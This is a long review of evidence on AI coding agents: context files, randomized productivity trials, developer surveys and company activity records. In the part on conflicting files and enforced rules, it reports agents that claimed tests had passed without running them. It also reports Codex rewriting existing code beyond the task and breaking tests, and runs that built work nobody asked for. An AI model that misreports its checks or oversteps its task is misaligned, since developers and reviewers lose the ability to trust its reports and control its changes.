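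Only one experiment here looked closely at variation between runs, and it was very small. *Measuring AGENTS.md* (Griffiths, 2026) tested GitHub's Copilot on two tasks in one project, with and without a twelve-line context file. After one run of each, the file seemed to make the harder task 44% slower and 41% more expensive. After five runs of each, the median time with the file was about 10% lower on the harder task and 27% lower on the easier one.

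On the harder task, two of the five runs without the file wasted time finding their way around the project again or building a finished version that nobody had asked for, while none of the five runs with the file did. Preventing occasional bad runs would be the kind of reliability developers want, but if the file had no effect, a two-to-zero split in its favor would still happen by chance about 22% of the time.

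None of these studies had maintainers do a blind review of code written with and without a context file. That would show whether following more rules leads to more accepted changes.

### Reference files

Before coding agents existed, researchers were already giving models similar code from the same project. Khatri's review of earlier work includes RepoCoder, a 2023 system that searched a project for code resembling the unfinished lines, had the model write a draft, and searched again using the draft. These models received only the code that the software selected. A current agent can search the codebase by itself, so the developer mainly needs to say which of several examples to follow. Anthropic's guidance for Claude Code advises users to point the assistant to existing patterns.

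None of the recent experiments above compares the same request with and without a named reference file. The closest evidence comes from Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. They built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one set of conventions, and had Claude Code and Codex add a feature to each. When a standing instruction gave the existing code priority over the documentation, 91.4% of the agents' choices matched the code. Agents can copy conventions from code quite reliably when told to, but each project had only three to eight modules and no conflicting examples, which makes copying much easier than in a large, old codebase.

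A reference file is useful only if it resembles the new code in the ways that matter. He and colleagues give an example from Jinja. Its functions for picking the first, last or a random item from a list return a special "undefined" value when the list is empty. The function that adds up a list returns zero, and the one that joins text returns an empty string. An assistant that copied the first group while writing a new function for totals would match existing code but wrongly return "undefined" for an empty list.

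Existing code can also contain a safeguard that the request doesn't mention. In another of their tasks, DeepSeek added a new way to split text in Tiktoken, a library that breaks text into tokens. The existing code repaired certain invalid characters, and a comment explained why. DeepSeek left that repair out of the new code, but its change still passed all 18 tests of how the code behaved. A request that named the existing function and its repair step might have prevented the omission.

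RepoNorm tries to find a codebase's unwritten rules automatically by proposing a pattern and then looking for code that contradicts it. In a sample, 86% of the rules it produced were correct. That is good enough for a first draft that a developer then checks, but if a team gave the rules to its assistant without reviewing them, about one in seven would be wrong.

The reference file may be outdated. A codebase often contains old patterns that the team is gradually replacing, and the old examples can outnumber the new ones for years. A developer should choose a recent example that the team still approves of, and mention any part that the assistant shouldn't copy, such as the date format in the request for the export page.

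### When the file and the code disagree

In Xu and Wu's 40 projects, the context file was always out of date. For example, it might call for `print` while every existing module used a logging library. Each agent attempted each project twice with the instruction to follow the code and twice without it, for 320 runs in total.

Without the instruction, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 runs, including those 2, and the original tests failed after 17 of the rewrites. With the instruction, neither agent rewrote existing code, both reported the conflicts they found in every run, and all the tests passed.

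Xu and Wu attribute this to where the text appears in the model's context. The harness presents the context file as an instruction, while the existing code arrives as tool output. Companies train models to give instructions priority over tool output so that a malicious web page can't take control of an agent. The explanation fits the results, because one added instruction reversed the agents' behaviour.

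However, the experiment couldn't show what happens when the file is right and the code is outdated. Suppose a team has moved a quarter of its modules from `print` to logging and has updated the context file. An instruction to follow existing code would lead the agent to copy the old style. Xu and Wu's instruction is probably a good default for projects with neglected context files, but during such a change the file needs a more specific rule, such as "Use logging in new code, and leave `print` in the old modules".

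*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes agents making the opposite mistake of copying nearby code that breaks a written standard. Its examples come from informal conversations with a model, so Xu and Wu's controlled experiment is better evidence of how often agents follow the file when the two conflict.

Outdated files are probably common. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that 73.8% of the AI configuration files in 441 company codebases had never changed since they were created. Some of those files may be new or still correct, but Xu and Wu cite a check of 356 public projects that found 23% had context files referring to code that no longer existed. For 24 days, a file in OpenAI's Codex project included an instruction for agents to update a deleted document.

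### Long files and many rules

Toolmakers recommend keeping context files short. According to Griffiths, Cursor suggests fewer than 500 lines and Anthropic fewer than 200, while Codex by default cuts off anything beyond 32 kilobytes. One reason came from research on earlier models, which, as Khatri notes, used information unevenly across a long prompt and often missed what was in the middle.

Direct evidence on context files is less clear. Gloaguen and colleagues found no relationship between a file's length and the success rate or cost. But the developers' files they studied averaged only 641 words, and the longest had about 2,000, so the result doesn't show that a 10,000-word file would be harmless. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* mentions a study by McMillan in which the way a file was organised had no detectable effect on compliance over 1,650 Claude Code sessions, so a team probably doesn't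 need to spend much time rearranging its headings.

A more basic problem is the number of rules, which averaged about 23 per run in Dang and colleagues' experiment. If an agent followed each rule 95% of the time, independently, it would follow all 23 in only 31% of runs. At 99%, it would do so in 79% of runs. An agent can therefore follow nearly every rule and still regularly produce work that somebody has to correct.

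In a long session, an agent is less likely to overlook a rule in a context file than one stated in conversation, but everything it has read since can still distract it from the rule. Sharma lists long contexts as one cause of broken rules but didn't measure how much they contribute. None of the other experiments compared how well agents follow the same rule early and late in a session.

### Rules that a program enforces

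A written rule only makes the right behaviour more likely. A program can enforce some rules much more reliably. A formatter rewrites the layout of code, so every run ends up with the same spacing and line breaks. A linter looks for forbidden patterns and reports where they are. A test can check a project's structure, for example that no page queries the database directly.

Sharma's system, ContextCov, turns the rules in a context file into such checks. For example, the file for Microsoft's code editor VS Code forbids the command `npm run compile`. ContextCov blocks the command and shows the agent the rule it was about to break. Other checks examine the finished code and report the line that needs to change.

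Sharma compared three setups, using GPT-5.2 on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite. The first gave the agent only the written rules. The second added feedback from another AI model that reviewed the work, and the third instead added feedback from ContextCov's checks. Both allowed up to five rounds of feedback.

| Setup | Final changes that broke no rule | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
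| Written rules and an AI reviewer | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Written rules and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

The first column exaggerates the benefit of automatic checks, because the same checks gave the feedback and scored the results. The checks also made mistakes, since people confirmed only 83% of a sample of violations reported in existing code. The second column doesn't have the same scoring problem, because the benchmark's own tests decided whether a task was solved. The checks were associated with 13 more solved tasks, a statistically significant gain, although Sharma ran each task only once per setup. The average run took 422 seconds with the checks and 328 without them.

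*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a developer who recorded 118 failures by coding agents, nearly all within about six weeks, and added automatic checks to prevent some of them. The checks sometimes raised false alarms, which can take up a lot of time, and one false alarm recurred weeks later. A check on a common command needs to be very accurate because it runs many times a day.

Some rules are too vague for a program to enforce completely. He and colleagues tested their own checks on 341 changes that each broke a rule on purpose. The checks missed 39, all of which contained misleading documentation. A program can confirm that a changelog has a new entry, but a person has to judge whether the entry is accurate. A person also has to judge whether a change follows rules such as "keep the design simple".

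Important checks should run automatically on every pull request. If the context file only tells the agent to run the linter, the agent may not run it, or may report that the code passed without running the linter. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a study in which some agents wrote that all tests had passed when they hadn't run a check to support that claim.

### What to put in a context file

The evidence favours a short file, written or at least edited by someone who knows the project, that covers what an agent is likely to get wrong. Good candidates are unusual tools and commands, conventions that differ between projects, warnings about slow tests, and files that the agent must not edit. If a program can enforce a rule, it should, and the file needs only the instructions for running it. General descriptions of the codebase are harder to justify unless the project has little other documentation,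 yet they make up about 30% of the statements in existing files.

Griffiths suggests finding the rules for a context file by giving an agent a small task and adding a line for each wrong guess it makes. This keeps the file short and based on real mistakes. Someone also has to remove lines that are no longer true. Jarmak recommends testing whether a component of an agent system helps by removing it and running the evaluation again, and a team can test a context file the same way.

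Existing rule files may also give too little help with testing. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites research showing that these files often include the command that runs the tests but contain less guidance on designing good tests. Supplying a well-written test as a reference file can help, because it shows more than a general instruction to test thoroughly.

### A before-and-after test

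A team can test one rule with a fairly small experiment:

1. Choose a rule that a program can check, such as keeping database queries in one folder.
2. Find about 35 finished tasks to which the rule applies, and restore the code to its state before each one.
3. Run each task once with the rule in the context file and once without it. Keep the model and harness the same, and mix the order of the runs.
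4. Compare how often the two sets of runs followed the rule, passed the tests and needed corrections from a reviewer.

If the file raises compliance from 60% to 90%, 35 tasks give about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Dang and colleagues found an improvement of roughly that size for commit rules. Many other effects are smaller, so detecting them would take more tasks.

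Detecting an improvement in the overall success rate is much harder. Khatri estimates that a team would need 120 to 200 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain. With three runs of each task in each of the two conditions, that is 720 to 1,200 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a context file cost an average of $1.15 per run on Gloaguen and colleagues' new tasks. At that price, the total would be about $830 to $1,380. For many teams, finding 120 suitable tasks with good tests would be a bigger obstacle than the price.

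Running the same tasks more often can help considerably. In Khatri's example with 17 tasks, going from three runs per task to ten raises the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, although Khatri says that extra runs barely help. Adding tasks is still better if the team can find them, because more tasks cover more of its work.

Measuring consistency requires repeated runs. A team could run each of the 35 tasks three times in each condition (210 runs in total) and count the tasks on which all three runs followed the rule. If every task were equally difficult, increasing compliance from 60% to 90% would raise that count from about 8 tasks to about 26.

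## Randomized trials with developers and what developers report

In early 2025, a randomized trial found that AI tools made experienced developers slower, although the developers thought the tools had sped them up. A second trial later that year suggested that the tools had begun to save time, but the result is hard to interpret because some developers were unwilling to work without AI.

### What random assignment adds

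Unlike a benchmark, a trial that times developers from start to finish includes the time they spend prompting the assistant, waiting for it, reviewing and repairing its output, and redoing failed work by hand.

Developers normally choose when to use AI, and many save it for easy, repetitive jobs. If those jobs take an hour and the others take two, AI will seem to halve the time even if it makes no difference. When researchers flip a coin to decide which tasks allow AI, the two groups of tasks are similar on average, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the AI.

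### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. These mature projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for new code.

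Each developer listed real bug fixes, features and other tasks, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. If it was, the developer could use any AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average, including any changes reviewers asked for, so a developer couldn't look fast by submitting poor code.

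The trial measured the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

Becker and colleagues estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%, so the slowdown could have been very small. In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but judging by the developers' predictions, the coin flips had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. The 19% estimate corrects for this.

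The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, that means they expected 76 minutes, took 119, and later thought they had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long and which would be short, but they misjudged how AI would change the time they took.

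### How far unreliability explains the slowdown

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to overuse it. They knew their code very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI's output was unreliable, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects. The researchers didn't estimate how much each factor contributed, and they describe this part of their analysis as speculative.

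Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor's AI generated. Three quarters said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and doing the work by hand.

In screen recordings of 44 tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. On a task that takes 119 minutes instead of 100, that is about 11 minutes, or more than half the extra time. But they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, so the 11 minutes can't simply be subtracted from the slowdown.

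Familiarity with the code also matters, because an expert who can do a task quickly by hand has less time to save. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task developers knew best. By contrast, a developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when someone saves a version of the code, estimated that AI had saved three hours. The results are therefore compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

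One participant, the only active maintainer of a project that reproduces much of a web browser in JavaScript, did nine tasks with AI and ten without. When asked to write a lot of similar tests, the agent did not follow conventions visible in neighbouring files, such as linking to the bug report at the top of each test. With a better prompt, it sometimes wrote three or four good tests in a row, but then went wrong again, and the maintainer had to restart the session. One batch of tests took 4 hours and 20 minutes instead of the predicted hour.

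The maintainer hadn't written a context file, because it didn't seem worth the time for nine tasks. Getting the agent to do repetitive work was more fun than writing nearly identical tests by hand, which may be one reason developers felt faster than they were.

### The second trial

METR started another trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. By then, many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in a February 2026 post, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

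| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither of the new results is statistically significant. Combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a time saving of about 6%, with an interval from roughly 16% less time to 5% more. The evidence that the effect has changed since the first trial is stronger. If AI's true effect had stayed the same, the chance of a difference as large as the one between the first two rows would be about 2%, by a rough calculation. However, the ten developers who returned may not be typical of the original 16.

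METR considers the new estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

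Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time on three of them and makes no difference to the other seven, so it saves 15% overall. If the developer submits only those seven to the trial, the trial will find no saving.

Another problem was that one developer didn't finish any of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

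METR thinks the results probably understate the true saving, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. This seems reasonable, but it assumes that AI would have helped most with the tasks developers held back. They held back tasks on which they expected AI to help, and in the first trial such expectations were wrong on average. Turning down $50 an hour shows that developers value AI, but they may value it partly because it makes the work easier, as some participants in the first trial said it did.

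### A trial that compared two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) used a design that avoids both problems by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours to speed up a script that gives an AI model further training. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

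This pilot measured the gain from a better model rather than the gain from having AI at all. The task also suits AI unusually well because a computer can measure the result. A newer model might save much less time on work that a person has to check.

### Why other trials found gains

Several earlier trials found that developers worked faster with AI. In 2023, Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server in JavaScript, and those with GitHub Copilot, which then mainly suggested code as they typed, were 56% faster. In a Google trial of 96 engineers, described in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), those with AI were about 21% faster, though the result became less statistically significant after the researchers controlled for other factors.

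The largest study combined field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), it covered 4,867 developers and found an average gain of 26%. Junior developers gained the most, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. The result for those senior developers is closer to METR's first result than the overall average is.

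| Trial | Developers | Work | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Varied experience | A basic web server | Time | 56% faster |
| Google | Company engineers | A set task | Time | 21% faster |
| Microsoft, Accenture and a third company | Junior and senior staff | Their normal work | Pull requests | 26% more |
| METR, early 2025 | Experts in their own projects | Real tasks listed in advance | Time | 19% slower |
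| METR, late 2025 | Experienced open-source developers | Real tasks listed in advance | Time | About 6% faster, not significant |

METR's first trial had a worse result than earlier studies even though its developers had better models. Becker and colleagues point out that the earlier studies generally tested models no more capable than GPT-4. The difference in results probably depends more on the kind of work than on the models. Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a basic web server, which requires no knowledge of an existing codebase, and models' training data includes many similar programs. They also gave the programmers the tests that their code had to pass.

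Results also depend on how productivity is measured. By a count of pull requests, a developer who splits the same work into 126 instead of 100 appears 26% more productive. METR avoided this problem by defining the tasks before randomizing them. However, unlike a count of pull requests, its method leaves out useful extra work that developers would never have started without AI.

The gains also vary between companies. An earlier analysis, cited in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), found that Copilot raised the number of pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft but by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes the field experiments as split, with some finding no significant change in merged pull requests. The problem is partly that researchers measure productivity in many ways. Wittig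 and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 measures across the studies they reviewed, although a typical study used about five.

Most of these trials are also a poor guide to current agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) states that every earlier productivity study it covers tested tools that complete code or answer questions. That is a little too strong, because METR's developers could already use Cursor's agent in early 2025. However, they worked alongside it on one task at a time. Someone who runs several agents at once and reviews their work later may save much more time or have much more to check.

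None of the outcomes in the table measures how easily another developer could change the code a year later. In METR's first trial, the pull requests were of similar quality with and without AI, and reviewers' comments led to about the same amount of extra work. But those developers were experts who checked the code carefully, so the result may not apply to developers who check less carefully.

### What developers say about trust

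Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs one of the largest surveys of developers. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 people took part over seven weeks, and that about 14,300 of them answered a question about how much they trust the output of AI tools or agents at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48% |
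| I trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| I trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| I do not trust it for most tasks | 12% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

Nearly half of these developers say their trust in AI depends on whether the work is easy to check. Only 7% trust it for many tasks that include important decisions. Yet 62% of respondents have a favourable view of using AI tools, so many like tools they don't fully trust.

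Stack Overflow's 2026 trust figure of 87% isn't comparable with the 31% from 2025, though Stack Overflow calls the difference a huge increase. The 87% combines every answer that includes some trust. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), the 2025 survey found that 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it. A developer who checks everything because they distrust AI's accuracy could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and still have chosen the most popular answer in 2026.

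The most common problem with AI tools in the 2025 survey, named by 66%, was answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. Almost correct answers can easily become silent failures. The survey covers the tools of mid-2025, and current models may make fewer such mistakes.

Experienced developers were similarly cautious in a smaller study, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025). They planned the work before handing it to agents and checked everything the agents produced. They considered agents suitable for simple, well-described tasks but not for complex ones.

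Stack Overflow isn't entirely neutral, because it licenses its data to improve AI systems, although it doesn't sell a leading coding assistant. Our World in Data also warns that the respondents aren't a random sample, since frequent users of the site are more likely to see the survey. Developers who now ask an AI model instead of visiting Stack Overflow are probably underrepresented.

### Felt speed and measured speed

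METR's first trial is a strong reason not to treat developers' estimates of their own speed as measurements. The participants had just done the work, knew the code well and had used AI on some tasks but not on others, yet they got the direction of the effect wrong. People in an ordinary survey usually have even less to compare with, because they have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI.

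METR (2026) later surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR also asked about the value of their work in three differently worded questions, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much as without AI. Part of the difference is that people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise bother with. A researcher might build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a day, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

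Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the gap in the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

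Self-reports are better evidence of what developers use AI for, which faults annoy them and whether they want to keep using it. They could also show trends if surveys kept the same wording and kind of respondent, but survey results currently conflict even on the direction of change. METR's respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026.

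By contrast, InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that the share of developers in an Atlassian survey who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The models improved over that year, so worse tools are an unlikely explanation. Developers may have become more realistic, started to count the time they spend correcting AI output, or got used to AI and forgotten how long the work took before. Atlassian sells software to development teams, including AI features, and has a commercial interest in how companies respond to such findings, but it has little obvious reason to invent a fall in the time AI saves.

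## Records of working software teams

After companies adopt coding agents, their developers write much more code, but the companies finish only slightly more work, partly because reviewers send more of the code back. Writing code is only part of making software, so even a perfectly reliable agent would increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished work.

### What activity records can measure

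Development teams leave detailed records of their work. GitHub stores every commit (a saved change to the code), pull request and review comment, and issue trackers such as Jira store each task and the date someone finished it. Researchers can use these records to track the everyday work of hundreds of thousands of people over years, whereas METR's first trial had 16 developers.

Lines of code are a poor measure of value. An agent that writes 300 lines where 100 would do looks three times as productive, and leaves the team with more code to maintain. Counts of finished tasks are better, although a team can raise the count by splitting one task into three.

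Adoption isn't random either, since companies choose when to buy a tool. Researchers often deal with this by using difference-in-differences, which takes the change at companies that adopted the tool and subtracts the change over the same period at companies that hadn't. The result is the tool's effect only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the tool.

That condition can fail. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied 5,425 large companies that used GitHub's enterprise service. A basic comparison of this kind linked GitHub Copilot to a 1.8% increase in the number of software engineers, but the adopters' engineering teams had already been growing before they bought it. Raymond and Dillon then used contract review dates set before Copilot's launch, since companies with earlier reviews tended to buy it earlier, and estimated that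 Copilot cut the hiring of technical staff by 36% (95% interval 3% to 65%). Hiring and staff numbers are slightly different measures, but accounting for the timing of adoption led to a very different conclusion.

### 718 companies before and after adoption

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied difference-in-differences to about 300 million work events at 718 companies. The August version of their paper covers about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

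The companies adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare early adopters with companies that adopted later or not at all. They argue that the timing depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took, which should have little to do with a company's growth. That is plausible, but Raymond and Dillon's result is a reason for some caution.

Chen and Stratton estimated separate effects for agents and for the older tools that suggest code or answer questions in a chat.

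| Measure | Suggestion and chat tools | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Jira issues resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |
| Jira epics (whole features or projects) resolved | Small rise, not significant | Small rise, not significant |

A team resolves an issue once the code is in use, so resolved issues measure finished work. For agents, the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues. Even with a 12% increase, companies would have resolved about 9% fewer issues per pull request than before, because pull requests rose 23% (1.12 / 1.23 = 0.91).

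If issues had become larger, that could have hidden a productivity gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time didn't change. Companies could also have used any extra productivity to cut staff instead of finishing more work. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in the number of engineers, but they couldn't rule out a fall of up to 13.8%.

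A revised version of the paper from 14 November has somewhat different results. It covers 655 companies and runs to August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026) in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose 44%, pull requests 35.7% and resolved issues 13.7%. Chen and Stratton call the rise in resolved issues borderline significant.

The new estimate for finished work is above the upper limit in the August version. Agents may have become more useful in the five extra months, but the set of companies also changed, so the reason isn't clear. Still, the companies' pull requests grew much faster than their finished work.

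### Review as a bottleneck

Chen and Stratton trace the agents' shortfall to code review. Reviews took longer, more pull requests needed revisions, and reviewers left more comments. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article about the paper, gives figures from the August version. Average review time rose 49%, and comments per pull request rose 35%. The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled, rising 12 percentage points from 13%.

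In the November version, according to Woodruff, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review itself took 58.5% longer.

In Chen and Stratton's model, AI changes the amount and quality of code developers produce, but the code still has to go through review before it becomes finished software. If reviewers are short of time, extra code waits in a queue, and worse code makes the queue longer because each pull request takes more time to review.

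This effect can be strong. Suppose a team's reviewers can do 100 reviews a week and send back the same share of pull requests at every round. If they send back 13%, the team finishes 87 changes a week. If they send back 25%, it finishes 75, however much code the agents write. If the team then increases its reviewing capacity by 14%, it finishes about 86, almost as many as it did when reviewers sent back 13%. Pipeline Mag reports that the share of workers who did reviews rose by 14%.

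Companies can't easily solve this problem by hiring, because reviewers need to know the code. Woodruff reports that people already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. According to Pipeline Mag, nearly 80% of companies had used AI review tools by March 2026, but the tools had commented on or reviewed only 10.8% of pull requests.

Chen and Stratton also used their model to project output to 2031. Woodruff reports that projected output rises 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Five-year projections in a fast-changing field are very uncertain, so these figures mainly show how much the model's projected output depends on the speed of review.

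### Worse drafts or just more of them

Review times can rise even if the agents' code is no worse, because a small increase in work can cause a large increase in waiting when reviewers are already busy. In a simple queue with reviewers busy 59% of the time, 23% more pull requests of unchanged quality would make each one take about 49% longer, which matches the rise reported in the August version.

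The number of pull requests can't so easily explain why reviewers asked for changes nearly twice as often, because overworked reviewers have a reason to ask for fewer changes. The pull requests hadn't become significantly larger, either.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much each factor adds to reviewing. If reviewers send back 25% of pull requests at each round instead of 13%, a finished change needs an average of 1.33 reviews instead of 1.15, an increase of 16%. The number of pull requests rose 23%, so volume would account for a little over half of the extra reviewing and additional rounds for the rest. If worse drafts also take longer to read, quality would account for a larger share.

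But reviewers may have become stricter. A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their company began requiring a senior engineer to approve all AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one person could approve changes on the junior engineer's project, and that person looked at the work about once a week. Such a rule delays good code as well as bad, but the delay is still partly due to the assistants' unreliability, because earlier failures led to the rule.

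AI review tools may also have inflated the number of comments. Pipeline Mag reports that they wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the 35% rise includes those comments, and the tools wrote none before, people's own comments rose by only about 4% (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04). The tools are a much weaker explanation for the 12-point rise in requested changes. They reviewed only 10.8% of pull requests, so they couldn't account for the whole rise even if they had requested changes on every one.

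Developers may also have changed what they submit. Someone who used to test and reread code before opening a pull request may now leave that to the reviewer, or may use an agent to work on unfamiliar code. Either change would make the drafts worse, but the agent wouldn't be the only cause.

The code that companies merged doesn't seem to have become worse. According to Woodruff, the November version found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Jellyfish also wrote of an early version of the study that code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Woodruff concludes that reviewers are catching the extra mistakes, which fits the evidence. But the number of bug reports doesn't show how serious the bugs were, and companies that pay for engineering analytics may review code more carefully than most.

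Lower draft quality is therefore a likely but unproven cause of the bottleneck. A direct test would have agents and developers write first drafts for the same tasks, and reviewers grade them without knowing who wrote each one.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 individual developers, rather than companies, between 2022 and 2026. They combined public GitHub data with Microsoft's records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They didn't use developers from the same year because many who appeared not to use AI were probably using it privately.

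Each generation of tools increased coding activity further. Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, by a total of about 140% when developers also used interactive agents such as Claude Code, and by a total of 180% when they added agents that work on a task on their own. The gains were much smaller for measures closer to a finished product.

| Measure | Level with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
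|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Interactive agents had the same pattern by themselves. They increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that more code is a poor substitute for the human work that has to follow. Suppose code and human work matter equally at first, and the amount of human work stays the same. Multiplying the code by x then multiplies the output of that stage by:

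(0.5 × x^(−3) + 0.5)^(−1/3)

Twice as much code gives 21% more output. Even an unlimited amount of code gives only 26% more, because human work becomes the limit.

These estimates may exaggerate the effect of the tools, because a developer may start using an agent just as a big project begins. The researchers required both developers in each matched pair to be active on the adoption date and, as a check, ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. These steps help, but matching developers on past activity can't account for what they plan to do next.

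Some of the shrinkage is also harmless. A team that releases monthly can put twice as many improvements into each version without releasing more often. The drop from lines of code to commits is mostly due to longer commits, which now have about six times as many lines.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, though hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not risen on any of the four. The apps may have been poor, or users may not have found them yet.

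Chen and Stratton found that agents increased pull requests by 23%, far less than the 150% that Demirer and colleagues found. One reason is that Chen and Stratton measured whole companies, where some developers hardly use the tools, while Demirer and colleagues measured people who had adopted them. Another is that public GitHub projects include many small ones where nobody else has to approve the code.

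Both studies found that the gains shrink on the way to finished software. Only Chen and Stratton recorded what happened during review, so their study is better evidence on whether unreliable code slows teams down. Demirer and colleagues infer from the shrinkage that people are the bottleneck, and they acknowledge that they could measure software quality only indirectly. Their study is better evidence on how the generations of tools differ. Pipeline Mag reports that a newer version of the Demirer study, with more than 500,000 developers, found an effect of 240% on commits but still only 30% on releases.

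### Whether developers test and review less

Developers who rely on agents might become careless about testing and review. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers in 103 projects before and after the projects began using agents, with a control group of 228 developers on projects without agent activity.

Developers tested slightly more after adopting agents, by all three measures. Their pull request descriptions became 76.8% longer, though the agents may have written some of that text. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more likely to end in approval, but the same happened in the control group, so agents probably weren't the cause.

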